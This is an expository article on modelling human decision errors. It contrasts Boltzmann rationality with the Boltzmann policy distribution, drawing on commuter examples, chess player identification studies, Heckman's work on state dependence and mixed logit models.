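# Modeling persistent human mistakes with the Boltzmann policy distribution

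## What does it mean to treat a person's mistakes as independent?

A robot that shares a kitchen with someone, or a car approaching a crossing, needs to predict what the nearby person will do next. Engineers get these predictions from human models, which are programs that take in a person's situation and return a probability for each thing the person might do. Many of these models assume that the person pursues a goal specified by the modeler fairly well, and add randomness to cover the times when they don't. Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of this sort, treats each mistake as independent of the others, so a wrong turn on Monday is no reason to expect the same wrong turn on Tuesday. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposed a replacement in which a person settles on one imperfect way of acting and sticks to it.

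### A walk to work

A person walks to the office every morning. Their position at a given moment, such as a street corner, is the *state*, s. Turning left or going straight is an *action*, a, which leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness (a light may turn red). A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. If the walker cares only about time, each minute on foot might subtract one point. The rewards of a whole walk add up to its *return*. Later rewards usually count for a little less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The sum is then called the discounted return.

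The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and γ together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds over time. The full definition in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also includes a rule for where the task starts and a time limit, which may be infinite. "Markov" means that where the walker ends up next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the walker got there.

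A *trajectory*, τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, such as home, left, corner, straight on, and so on until the office door. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, including corners the walker has never visited. The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. A policy therefore describes how the walker behaves every morning, not just on the one morning that a trajectory records.

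### Better routes, exponentially more often

Boltzmann rationality is a statement about trajectories. The probability that a person acts out a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big\}$$

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. If two routes differ in return by one point, the model puts the odds in favor of the better one at $e^{\beta}$ to 1. The odds are even when β is 0, about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 20 to 1 when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the probability of the worse route approaches zero. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so we can infer only the product of β and the rewards from a person's choices, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*.

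The natural reading of β is skill, but researchers have also read it in other ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula from a person who settles for a good enough result. Many distributions over choices would reach the required average reward. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, so it adds no further assumption about the person. The more shortfall the person tolerates, the lower β is. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), β is instead a robot's confidence in its model of the person nearby.

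The model is useful mostly for practical reasons. It needs a reward function and little or no human data. Many tasks have an obvious goal, such as getting to the office or delivering soup, so a computer can use the goal and a map to predict what people will do before anyone has observed them. For a new town, the modeler swaps the map and runs the computation again. The model also gives every physically possible trajectory a nonzero probability, so it still works when a real person takes an odd step. The same formula can also be used to infer rewards from actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes predicting actions from rewards and recovering rewards from actions as two queries in one model.

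The main alternative is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded human behavior without specifying a goal. It has worked for driving, arm movements and pedestrian movement, but it needs many recordings from the setting in question, and a model trained in one setting may fail in another.

Pitis traces the exponential rule for single choices to Duncan Luce's work of 1959. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied it to whole paths in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for 12 weeks, used some of the trips to estimate how much drivers minded various kinds of road and turn, and then predicted the remaining trips from their start and destination. On average, the model's most likely path matched the real one for 79% of the distance. Assuming the fastest route gave 72%, and the closest rival gave just under 78%, a modest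 difference. They also fitted one set of road preferences to all the drivers, so the model could represent one driver's private habit only as noise.

The model is still the standard choice. Pitis calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to earn reward. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe it as the usual assumption when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

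### One policy behind every trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues found that the formula reduces to "a single stochastic policy", although it looks as if the person surveyed all possible mornings and drew one. The derivation is short in the simplest case, where each action has a certain outcome, there is no discounting, the starting point is fixed and the streets never loop back.

Begin at the office and work backwards. Give the office a value V of 0. For any earlier state, where action a leads to the next state s′, define

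$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{a} \exp\{\beta\, Q(s,a)\}$$

Q is the value of an action. V is a softened maximum of the Q values: close to the best of them when one action stands out, and somewhat above it when several are about equally good. Now let the walker choose by the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\}$$

These probabilities add up to one at every corner, because V has exactly the size that makes them do so. To find the probability of a whole trajectory, multiply the factors for its steps. The step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ contributes $\exp\{\beta(R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t))\}$. The $V(s_{t+1})$ in one factor cancels the $-V(s_{t+1})$ in the next, all the way along, and what survives is

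$$\exp\Big\{\beta \sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big\} \cdot \exp\{-\beta V(s_1)\}$$

The last factor is the same for every trajectory, since every walk starts at home. So the probability is proportional to the exponential of the return, which is Boltzmann rationality again. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) contains the same cancellation argument, and Gleave and Toyer give a version with discount factors. The policy is called the *maximum-entropy policy* because it maximizes expected return plus a bonus for each choice along the way, equal to 1/β times that choice's entropy.

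An example from Ziebart and colleagues illustrates the recursion. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. One is separate from the start, and the other two share a first stretch and then fork. Boltzmann rationality gives each path a probability of one third, and so does the policy. Because the fork offers two good continuations, its soft value is higher by (1/β) log 2, so the walker takes the shared stretch two times in three and then picks either branch with equal probability. (A cruder model, which applies the exponential rule to the best return still attainable after each action, gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each.) The example also hints at a known weakness, that near-duplicates together receive a large share of the probability. In an example from Pitis, ten of eleven equally good answers are paraphrases of one another, and those ten receive about 91% of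 the total.

### Where the past drops out

Put luck back in, and the probability of a history is a product of the starting probability, the world's transitions and the policy's choices:

$$p(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T) = p(s_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose an observer has watched everything up to the current state $s_t$ and wants the probability of the next action. The observer divides the probability of the history with that action by the probability of the history without it. Every earlier factor appears in both and cancels. With h standing for all the states and actions before $s_t$, what remains is

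$$p(a_t \mid h, s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is the result that Laidlaw and Dragan build on. Once the observer knows the current state, past actions add nothing.

They state the link between the trajectory formula and the policy without qualification for worlds with discounting and chance, which is a little imprecise. Gleave and Toyer show that with discounting, the formula no longer matches the ordinary probability of a trajectory under the policy. Chance is a bigger problem. In their example, a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and ends in disaster the other half. The trajectory formula can make the successful run very probable merely because its return is high, although the walker can't control whether the shortcut succeeds. In worlds with chance, it is safer to use the maximum-entropy policy itself as the model. The independence does not depend on any of this, because returns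 are sums and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the past multiplies the weight of every possible next action by the same factor, which cancels.

Past actions matter only because they brought the person to the present state. For example, someone already halfway down a slow street will probably carry on down it. Adding yesterday's route to the state does not change the model's predictions as long as that route affects neither today's rewards nor today's streets, because the soft values are the same with or without it.

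A perfect decision-maker loses nothing by ignoring the past. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) notes that in a Markov system the optimal action does not depend on the past. For example, the best route from a street corner is the same however a person got there. Boltzmann rationality assumes that errors don't depend on the past either, but there is much less reason to believe this.

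### The commuter who keeps taking the slow route

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. An observer knows that B is the best route but sees the commuter take A four days in a row. Most people would bet on A for the fifth day. Boltzmann rationality still assigns most of the probability to B, because the commuter starts each morning in the same state, at home, and the model always makes the same prediction for the same state. If the probability of taking A on any one morning is p, the model gives four in a row a probability of p⁴, which makes the streak an unlikely coincidence. The probability of A on the fifth morning is still p, just as the chance of rolling a six with a die known to be fair is the same after four sixes.

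The observer could take past behavior into account by re-estimating β from it, as *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* does. Four slow mornings would lower β and bring the predicted probabilities of the three routes closer together. But B, the best route, remains the most likely for every β above zero, and at zero all three are equally likely, so the observer can never predict A as the most likely route. Horter and colleagues' method has the same limit. They lower β for individual judgments that a language model flags as probably biased, which makes the learning program give those judgments less weight but doesn't represent the direction of the bias. They object that the usual fixed β treats deviations as uniform noise. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, raised much the same objection three years earlier to methods that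 assume unbiased people and constant noise.

### Slips, habits and misread goals

The commuter may have taken route A for several reasons. They may have been daydreaming and missed the turn, in which case they will most likely take B tomorrow. This is a random slip, the only kind of error that Boltzmann rationality describes well. Or they may have learned route A in their first week and never reconsidered it, though they would be glad to arrive sooner. This is a consistent mistake, or *systematic suboptimality*, and they will most likely repeat it tomorrow. Or the commuter may not be making a mistake at all. They may take route A because it passes a bakery they like, and the observer is wrong about their goal because the reward function the observer wrote down counts only minutes.

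Four mornings on route A are poor evidence for a slip, but they fit the habit and the bakery equally well. An observer free to revise the reward function could conclude that the commuter prefers A and predict day five correctly, even if the real cause is habit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern in another setting, where estimates of an agent's preferences may also reflect its limits in planning and choosing. The difference hardly affects tomorrow's forecast, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to help, since a commuter with a bad habit may welcome directions to route B and one with a favorite bakery will not.

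A newcomer who is still trying out routes fits none of these descriptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models only an inability to optimize the true reward, not learning or exploration, so it adds the assumption that the person's estimates improve over time.

Laidlaw and Dragan rule out a misread goal by assuming that the observer knows the reward function, which is reasonable in a cooking game where the rules specify what earns points. The same assumption applies here until the discussion of inferring the reward from behavior. With the goal known, any remaining pattern in a person's deviations must come from how they pursue it.

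## Do people repeat their own mistakes?

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative to Boltzmann rationality, the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), depends on people usually doing what they did before when they return to a situation or meet one much like it. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest biases, muscle memory and limited capacity for computation as possible causes, and cite two personality psychology studies in support, though neither was about mistakes. Online chess provides better evidence because the same people make thousands of recorded decisions and a computer can measure how bad each one was.

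### Consistency in personality psychology

Psychologists have argued since 1968, when Walter Mischel raised the question, about whether people behave consistently from one situation to the next. In the older of the two studies that Laidlaw and Dragan cite, from 1991, David Funder and Randall Colvin filmed 140 undergraduates in three laboratory settings and collected descriptions of their personalities from friends and acquaintances. They found that behavior could be impressively consistent in its psychological meaning, both across the settings and between the laboratory and daily life, though some behaviors were more consistent than others. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, part of a textbook that cites this work, how loudly people talk and how much they gesture tend to carry over between situations, while goal-directed behavior, such as trying to impress someone,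 depends more on the situation.

The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) assumes only that people behave alike when the same kind of situation recurs, so it doesn't require consistency across different situations. A policy can prescribe different actions in different states, so someone who is quiet in every meeting and noisy at every lunch still follows a single policy.

The other study that Laidlaw and Dragan cite, *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency* (Sherman, Nave and Funder, 2010), comes closer to this. On four occasions over four weeks, 202 undergraduates described a situation from the day before and rated its psychological features. Both the similarity of the situations and personality predicted how consistently the students behaved.

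Even this consistency is weaker than repeating an act. W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* explains that consistency in this field means that people continue to differ from one another in the same ways. The loudest talker at a party may also be the loudest in a library, even though everyone there whispers. Single acts are much harder to predict than averages. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions, about 84 each. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, but averages over many occasions were.

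### Personal blunders in chess

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a typical human of a given strength would play. They picked 400 amateurs who had each played at least 20,000 games on the website Lichess and, for each player, trained a copy of Maia further on 80% of that player's games. On games not used in training, the personal models predicted the player's actual move 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best-matched version of Maia. For players with 20,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 56.4%. The personal models were more accurate on both good moves and serious blunders. They were also more accurate late in the game, when almost every position was new to them, so they had learned more than a list of positions and replies.

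The researchers then tried to identify players. They ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by one of the players and chose the model with the most correct predictions. It belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. When they used only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, the figure rose slightly, to 98.9%. A simpler program that used only how much each move hurt the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time. This is a problem for attempts to fix Boltzmann rationality by giving each person their own rationality coefficient, because the coefficient describes how serious a person's errors tend to be, and these players differed mostly in which errors they made.

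People are less predictable than an identification rate of 98% suggests, because small differences in prediction accuracy add up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and a wrong one predicts 50%. Over a hundred games, which contain roughly 4,000 moves by one player, the right model should make about 200 more correct predictions. If the two models' successes are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is about 45, so the right model very rarely does worse. It still gets 45% of the moves wrong. Diener and Larsen found the same gap in predictability between single acts and averages.

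Another worry is that chess players memorize their opening moves. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a different network to turn a set of games into a list of numbers describing the player's style. They then had it match 100 games by an unknown player to one of 2,844 candidates, using another 100 games by each candidate. With whole games, the network was right 98% of the time, but a crude program that only counted opening moves was right 93% of the time. When both started from move 15, the network still identified 86% of players it had never trained on, while the crude program fell to 24%. Skill doesn't explain the result either, since the network was right about 93% of the time among 522 players whose ratings were within 100 points of one another.

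One of their smaller findings, that a player's style depended heavily on the kind of position they had chosen, fits the psychology well. They split each player's games as White by whether the player had opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. By the network's measure of style, the two groups were, on average, as different from each other as from other people's games.

Later work extended these results to more people and another game. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, identified chess players among 47,864 candidates with 94.4% accuracy from 100 games, though their network had already trained on all of them. They also identified 86.7% of 2,000 players of Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play soccer. Rocket League players act in real time with little chance to deliberate, so personal patterns also appear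 in fast decisions.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) models individual chess players from fewer games than the 2020 method, which needed about 5,000 games per player before it improved on Maia. The newer method first learns from a varied set of well-documented players, then describes a new player partly by their resemblance to that set. Twenty games raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%, and 500 games raised it to about 53.7%. The method can therefore learn much of what it is able to learn about a player from a short record, but this adds only about two percentage points of accuracy. Tang and colleagues also note that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so some of the randomness in Boltzmann rationality is real.

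Habits learned against one set of opponents can also carry over to another. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modeled eight elite players using only their games against outsiders, then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games among the eight. With one of his two main methods, the simulated games best matched the real choice of openings when each model was assigned to its own player, out of all 40,320 possible assignments. However, that method did little to reproduce the pattern of wins, draws and losses, and openings are part of a player's chosen repertoire rather than mistakes.

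### Two explanations for a streak

These results show that people differ in lasting ways, but they don't show why a person repeats a choice. Economists studying unemployment faced the same problem decades ago. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, either because they were always at greater risk or because unemployment itself raised their risk.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, illustrates the two explanations with urns of colored balls. In a commuter version of his example, each commuter draws a ball from a personal urn every morning, takes route A if it is red and route B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If commuters start with different mixtures and the urns never change, past choices don't affect later ones. They still help an observer, because a run of red balls suggests that the urn contains a lot of red. Heckman calls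 these stable differences between people *heterogeneity*. Alternatively, everyone starts with the same mixture, but each trip on route A adds a red ball to the urn, which makes route A more likely next time. Heckman calls this *true state dependence*. "State" here means past experience, not the commuter's position on the map.

In the BPD, each person has one policy and keeps it, so the differences between people are stable. Stable differences predict streaks, but so does habit, where making a choice once makes it more likely the next time. The two explanations can give the same probabilities. Suppose each commuter in a town has a fixed probability p of taking route A, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of commuters who take A on both of the first two mornings is the average of p², which is 1/3. Now suppose instead that each commuter starts with one red ball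 and one black ball, draws one at random each morning and puts it back, takes A if it is red, and adds a red ball after every trip on A. The share is 1/2 × 2/3, which is also 1/3. After four mornings on A, the chance of a fifth is 5/6 in both versions. If the choices were independent and equally likely, it would still be 1/2.

The table gives the probability of every two-morning history. In the last column, each trip adds a ball of the chosen route's color.

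| First two mornings | Independent choices | Stable differences | Habit grows for A only | Habit grows for either route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, then B | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B, then A | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B, then B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A survey that asks each commuter about one morning can't distinguish any of these, because every column has half the town on route A on the first day. Records of each commuter's choices over successive days can help. With stable differences, the order of the choices doesn't matter, because a given commuter goes A then B with probability p(1 − p) and B then A with the same probability. If only route A builds a habit, "B, then A" becomes more common than "A, then B", because taking A first makes the commuter less likely to choose B next.

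Heckman's simplest test predicts a person's current choice from the same person's earlier choices, with a separate baseline for each person. Leaving out the baselines exaggerates the effect of past choices. He showed this with employment records of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, recent work made current work more likely, with an estimated effect of 0.136 in his statistical model. When he ignored unmeasured differences between the women, the estimate rose more than tenfold, to 1.46. Among women aged 30 to 44, he found strong evidence of such differences but no evidence that recent work affected current employment.

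In the last column of the table, each trip strengthens whichever route the commuter took. Every history then has exactly the same probability as under stable differences, for any number of mornings, so recorded choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations. An experiment could distinguish them. Suppose roadworks close route B on the first morning, so everyone has to take A. If differences are stable, half the commuters take A on the second morning, as they would have without the closure. If trips build habits, two thirds do. Heckman's analysis assumes that past choices don't alter the unmeasured differences, and he can't check this with his data.

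The chess studies didn't include an experiment of this kind. Players may blunder in characteristic ways because of how they see the board, or because playing a bad line many times has made it feel natural. Either would help a program predict the next move. The difference would matter to a coach, because making a player try something else for a week could break a habit but would do little about a lasting blind spot. Heckman points to a similar dispute over unemployment. A temporary jobs program can have permanent benefits if being out of work makes people less employable, but not if some people are simply less employable to begin with.

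### Stable differences in models of choice

Economists have a standard way to build stable differences into a model of repeated choice. The ordinary *logit* model applies the exponential rule of Boltzmann rationality to single choices, such as which refrigerator to buy. It treats a customer's choices as independent, given the measured features of the options. *Mixed Logit Models*, UK government guidance on forecasting travel demand, lists repeated choices among the settings where this assumption can be too restrictive.

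*Mixed logit* gives each customer a private set of weights, w, for features such as price and running costs. The weights vary across the population according to a distribution f(w), but in the basic version each customer keeps the same ones throughout. If option j on occasion t has features $x_{jt}$, the probability that a customer makes the choices $i_1, \dots, i_T$ is

$$P(i_1,\dots,i_T) = \int \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\exp(w \cdot x_{i_t t})}{\sum_j \exp(w \cdot x_{jt})}\right] f(w)\, dw$$

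The weights are fixed inside the brackets, so the choices are independent and their probabilities multiply. The integral then averages over the weights, which the modeler doesn't know, and this makes the choices correlated. A customer who bought the efficient refrigerator last time probably puts a high weight on efficiency and will probably buy an efficient appliance again. In *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, Revelt and Train (1998) applied the model to households choosing appliances under programs that offered rebates or loans for efficient ones.

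The same method can predict a particular customer's choices. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train first estimated the distribution of tastes among all the customers in a study of electricity suppliers, then combined it with one customer's observed choices to infer that customer's tastes. In the notation above, they multiplied f(w) by the bracketed term and rescaled the result to sum to one. The BPD uses past actions in much the same way, but it lets policies vary while the reward stays fixed. In mixed logit, people differ in their tastes, so a household that always buys the wasteful refrigerator is modeled as caring less about its electricity bill.

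### How long the patterns last

In their basic forms, both models assume that a person's distinguishing traits never change. The chess evidence supports this over months. McIlroy-Young and colleagues held out every game from December 2020, which was later than all their training data, and got qualitatively the same results as on earlier games. Tang and colleagues trained on the earliest positions from each new player's 2023 games and tested on the last 2,048 positions of that year. They also limited their data on the well-documented players to a single year, partly because players' strength and style change.

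Long practice doesn't seem to remove personal patterns. In the 2022 experiment, McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave the network the same number of games for every player, so prolific players didn't benefit from a longer record. Starting from move 15, it identified 86% of the unfamiliar players who had played at least 10,000 games and 90% of those who had played more than 40,000, though the latter group had only 20 people. Very strong players were harder to identify, and the network recognized only 31% of 408 high-ranking players among 2,157 candidates. It had trained on amateurs, which probably explains part of the drop. Personal models of grandmasters had also been hard to build in the 2020 study, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues conjectured that the strongest players choose near-optimal moves so often that a conventional chess engine already predicts them well. If so, personal error has less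 room to persist as players become more skilled, but practice alone may not have that effect.

However, these comparisons are between different people, and both studies of Lichess amateurs selected players whose ratings had stayed fairly steady. That excludes players who were improving quickly, who are the most relevant to the effect of practice. The studies don't follow beginners through repeated attempts at one task to see whether the error from the first attempt is still there on the tenth or hundredth.

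Heckman's results are a reason to expect this persistence to fade somewhat. He found that the unmeasured differences between women became less correlated as the time between two choices grew. In his urn example, someone replaces a random portion of the balls after every draw, whatever color was drawn, so old draws gradually stop being informative. If the correlation is 0.9 after one period and shrinks by the same factor each period, it is about 0.59 after five periods and 0.35 after ten. A policy that a person keeps forever corresponds to a correlation of 1.

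How much this matters depends on the task. Laidlaw and Dragan test their model on games lasting less than three minutes, which leaves little time for slow drift. But a newcomer's behavior may change fastest in the first few minutes at a task, and the chess records of people who have played thousands of games don't show how stable a beginner's mistakes are.

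## What does the Boltzmann policy distribution assume?

In Boltzmann rationality, a person acts with fresh randomness at every step. Laidlaw and Dragan add a random draw at the very beginning. In the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), a person draws one whole policy and follows it for as long as the observer watches. The draw favors policies with a high expected return J(π), by the same exponential rule that Boltzmann rationality applies to trajectories:

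$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}$$

The policy itself can still be random. For example, one policy is to take route A with probability 0.7. A person who has drawn this policy will vary their route from one morning to the next, but the probability stays fixed.

Laidlaw and Dragan introduce the formula by analogy with the one for trajectories. *Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) had already used the same form, but to train programs rather than to model people. There, the formula gives the distribution over policies that maximizes average return minus a penalty for departing from some starting distribution. The BPD is the solution when the penalty has a weight of 1/β. This gives it a justification much like the maximum-entropy argument for Boltzmann rationality, since it departs from the starting distribution no more than it must to reach a given average return.

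The formula also handles luck better than the trajectory formula, which can favor a gamble merely because winning would bring a high return. Suppose one action earns half a point for certain, and another earns one point or nothing on a coin toss. Both have the same expected return, so the BPD gives them equal chances. The trajectory formula exponentiates each outcome before averaging, so it gives the gamble a probability of 53% when β is 1 and 86% when β is 5. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, makes the same point with two actions that both have uncertain rewards.

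### The base measure

There are infinitely many policies, so "proportional to exp(βJ)" doesn't yet define any probabilities. The modeler also has to decide how much weight each region of policies has before reward enters. This weighting is the *base measure*, μ, and the full formula is

$$p(\pi) \propto \mu(\pi)\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}$$

Pitis discusses a similar rule for single actions, in which an action's probability is proportional to its probability under a reference policy times exp(βQ).

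Laidlaw and Dragan build their base measure from *Dirichlet distributions*. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. They use a separate, independent one for each state, always with the same *concentration* α for every action. If the state offers K actions and the policy gives them probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the density is

$$p_s(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i^{\alpha-1}$$

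When α is 1, every list of probabilities has the same density. When α is below 1, the density is concentrated where one action has nearly all the probability, so most policies are close to deterministic. When α is above 1, the density is concentrated around the even split, so most policies choose almost at random.

The concentration α therefore expresses how consistent people are. If a policy drawn from the base measure chooses twice in the same state, the two choices match with probability (α + 1)/(Kα + 1). Laidlaw and Dragan mostly use α = 0.2 in Overcooked, a cooking video game with six actions, so the probability is 55%. It would be 29% with α = 1, and 17% for someone who chose uniformly at random each time.

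### The commuter in numbers

Once the observer has seen some actions, the BPD serves as a prior, meaning the observer's beliefs before any evidence. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of each policy by the probability it gave to the actions the person took. With h standing for the states and actions before time t, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

$$p(\pi \mid h) \propto \mu(\pi)\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

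The probabilities of the world's own transitions are the same for every policy, so they cancel. To predict the next action, the observer averages over the policies that remain plausible:

$$p(a_t \mid h, s_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(\pi \mid h)\, d\pi$$

For example, suppose a commuter chooses between two routes each morning. Route A scores g points less than route B, with $\beta g = 0.2$, and the discount factor from one morning to the next is 0.9. Under Boltzmann rationality, only today's loss affects today's choice, because today's route doesn't affect tomorrow's. The odds of A against B are $e^{-0.2}$ to 1, or 0.82 to 1, so the probability of A is 0.45 every morning, whichever routes the commuter took before.

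In the BPD, a policy for this commuter is a single number p, the chance of taking A on any morning. The expected loss is pg per morning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total loss is pg(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10pg. With α = 1 the base measure is flat, so the density over p is proportional to exp(−2p). The average of p under this density is 0.34, which is the BPD's prediction for the first morning.

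Each morning on A multiplies the density by p. After four of them it is proportional to $p^4 e^{-2p}$, and the prediction for the fifth morning is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^5 e^{-2p}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^4 e^{-2p}\,dp} \approx \frac{0.0311}{0.0395} \approx 0.79$$

A morning on B would then lower it to 0.66. The table shows the predictions through the streak, with other values of α for comparison.

| Probability of A next | No mornings observed | After 1 on A | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
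|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| BPD, α close to 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BPD, α = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| BPD, α = 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| BPD, α very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With α = 1, the BPD gives A a lower probability than Boltzmann rationality does on the first morning, but it makes four mornings on A in a row more than twice as likely (9% against 4%). Most of the learning comes from the base measure, not the reward. If β were zero, the model would match the town in which commuters' chances of taking A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prediction after four mornings would be 5/6, or 0.83. The reward lowers this only to 0.79. Extreme values of α make the model unhelpful for a person who is consistent but not perfectly so, because one morning fixes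 all later predictions when α is close to 0, and the predictions never change when α is very large.

The base measure also depends on how the modeler lists the actions. If the modeler splits route A into two actions, one for each sidewalk, and keeps α = 1 for all three actions, the base measure favors policies that often take A. The BPD's first prediction for A rises from 0.34 to 0.54, exactly as if the observer had already seen the commuter take A once. Boltzmann rationality has the same weakness, and its prediction rises from 0.45 to 0.62. Pitis's remedy for single choices is to group near-duplicates and choose between the groups first. In the BPD, a modeler who notices the duplication can restore the original prediction by giving each sidewalk a concentration of 1/2.

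### Why β weighs more on a persistent mistake

Taking route A on a single morning gives g less reward than taking B, which makes it 0.82 times as likely. A policy of always taking A gives 10g less than always taking B, so its exp(βJ) is only 0.14 times as large. The coefficient β is the same in both cases, but in the BPD it multiplies the loss summed over all the mornings.

In other tasks too, a policy that makes a bad action slightly more likely in some state loses reward on every visit to that state, with later visits discounted. So the BPD assumes that people are most careful about the choices they face most often. This is somewhat plausible, because people have more chances to notice a mistake they make often. But a commuter who took route A in the first week and never thought about it again didn't add up the losses over future mornings, and may keep a habit with large losses as easily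 as one with small losses.

The BPD's prediction here depends heavily on the discount factor. If it were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the losses would add up to 100g and the density would be proportional to exp(−20p). The BPD would then give A a probability of 0.05 on the first morning and only 0.25 after four mornings on A. A would become the more likely choice only after ten mornings in a row. Boltzmann rationality would still give 0.45 every morning, because its prediction for this commuter doesn't depend on the discount factor.

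The same value of β therefore has a different meaning in the two models. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both in their experiments because they found that lower values brought the return close to zero. Their discount factor in Overcooked was 0.99. Using the same β keeps the comparison simple, but the two models still penalize a mistake that recurs throughout a game by different amounts.

Tolpin saw a related effect in a small grid with a slippery floor, where a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. He compared a distribution over deterministic policies with *entropy regularization*, which trains one random policy to maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, like the maximum-entropy policy. The entropy-regularized policy sometimes walked into the outer wall, because this added randomness and it could choose again on the next step. The distribution over policies gave such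 moves little weight, because a deterministic policy that walks into the wall does so every time it is in that cell and escapes only when the floor carries it sideways.

### Committing to a choice or making it again

Tolpin's method plans an artificial agent's actions, but it uses nearly the same distribution as the BPD. He gives every deterministic policy the same weight before accounting for reward, which corresponds to α close to 0. He has no separate β because scaling the rewards has the same effect. He interprets the spread of the distribution as uncertainty about the agent's preferences rather than as human error.

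He illustrates the difference between a distribution over policies and entropy regularization with a state that an agent can revisit. The better action ends the task and earns one point. The worse action earns nothing. It ends the task half the time and otherwise returns the agent to the same state to choose again.

There are two deterministic policies. One always takes the better action and has an expected return of 1. The other always takes the worse action and has an expected return of 0. Their weights are e and 1, so the better action has a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

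Entropy regularization gives the better action only 0.55. The value V of being in the state must satisfy

$$V = \log\big(e^{V/2} + e^{1}\big)$$

The first term belongs to the worse action, which has an even chance of leading back to a state worth V. The solution is V ≈ 1.60, which is more than the one point that anyone can earn because it includes the bonus for randomness. The worse action is worth half of that, or 0.80, and the better action is worth 1. This gap of 0.2 is much smaller than the gap between 0 and 1, so the odds in favor of the better action are only $e^{0.2}$ to 1.

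The difference arises because entropy regularization lets the agent choose again each time it visits a state. An agent that takes the worse action and returns to the same state can still take the better one, so the mistake loses little reward. Under a distribution over deterministic policies, an agent that takes the worse action will take it on every visit. If the state could never recur, the two methods would agree. Tolpin shows that they give the same probabilities when there is only one decision to make.

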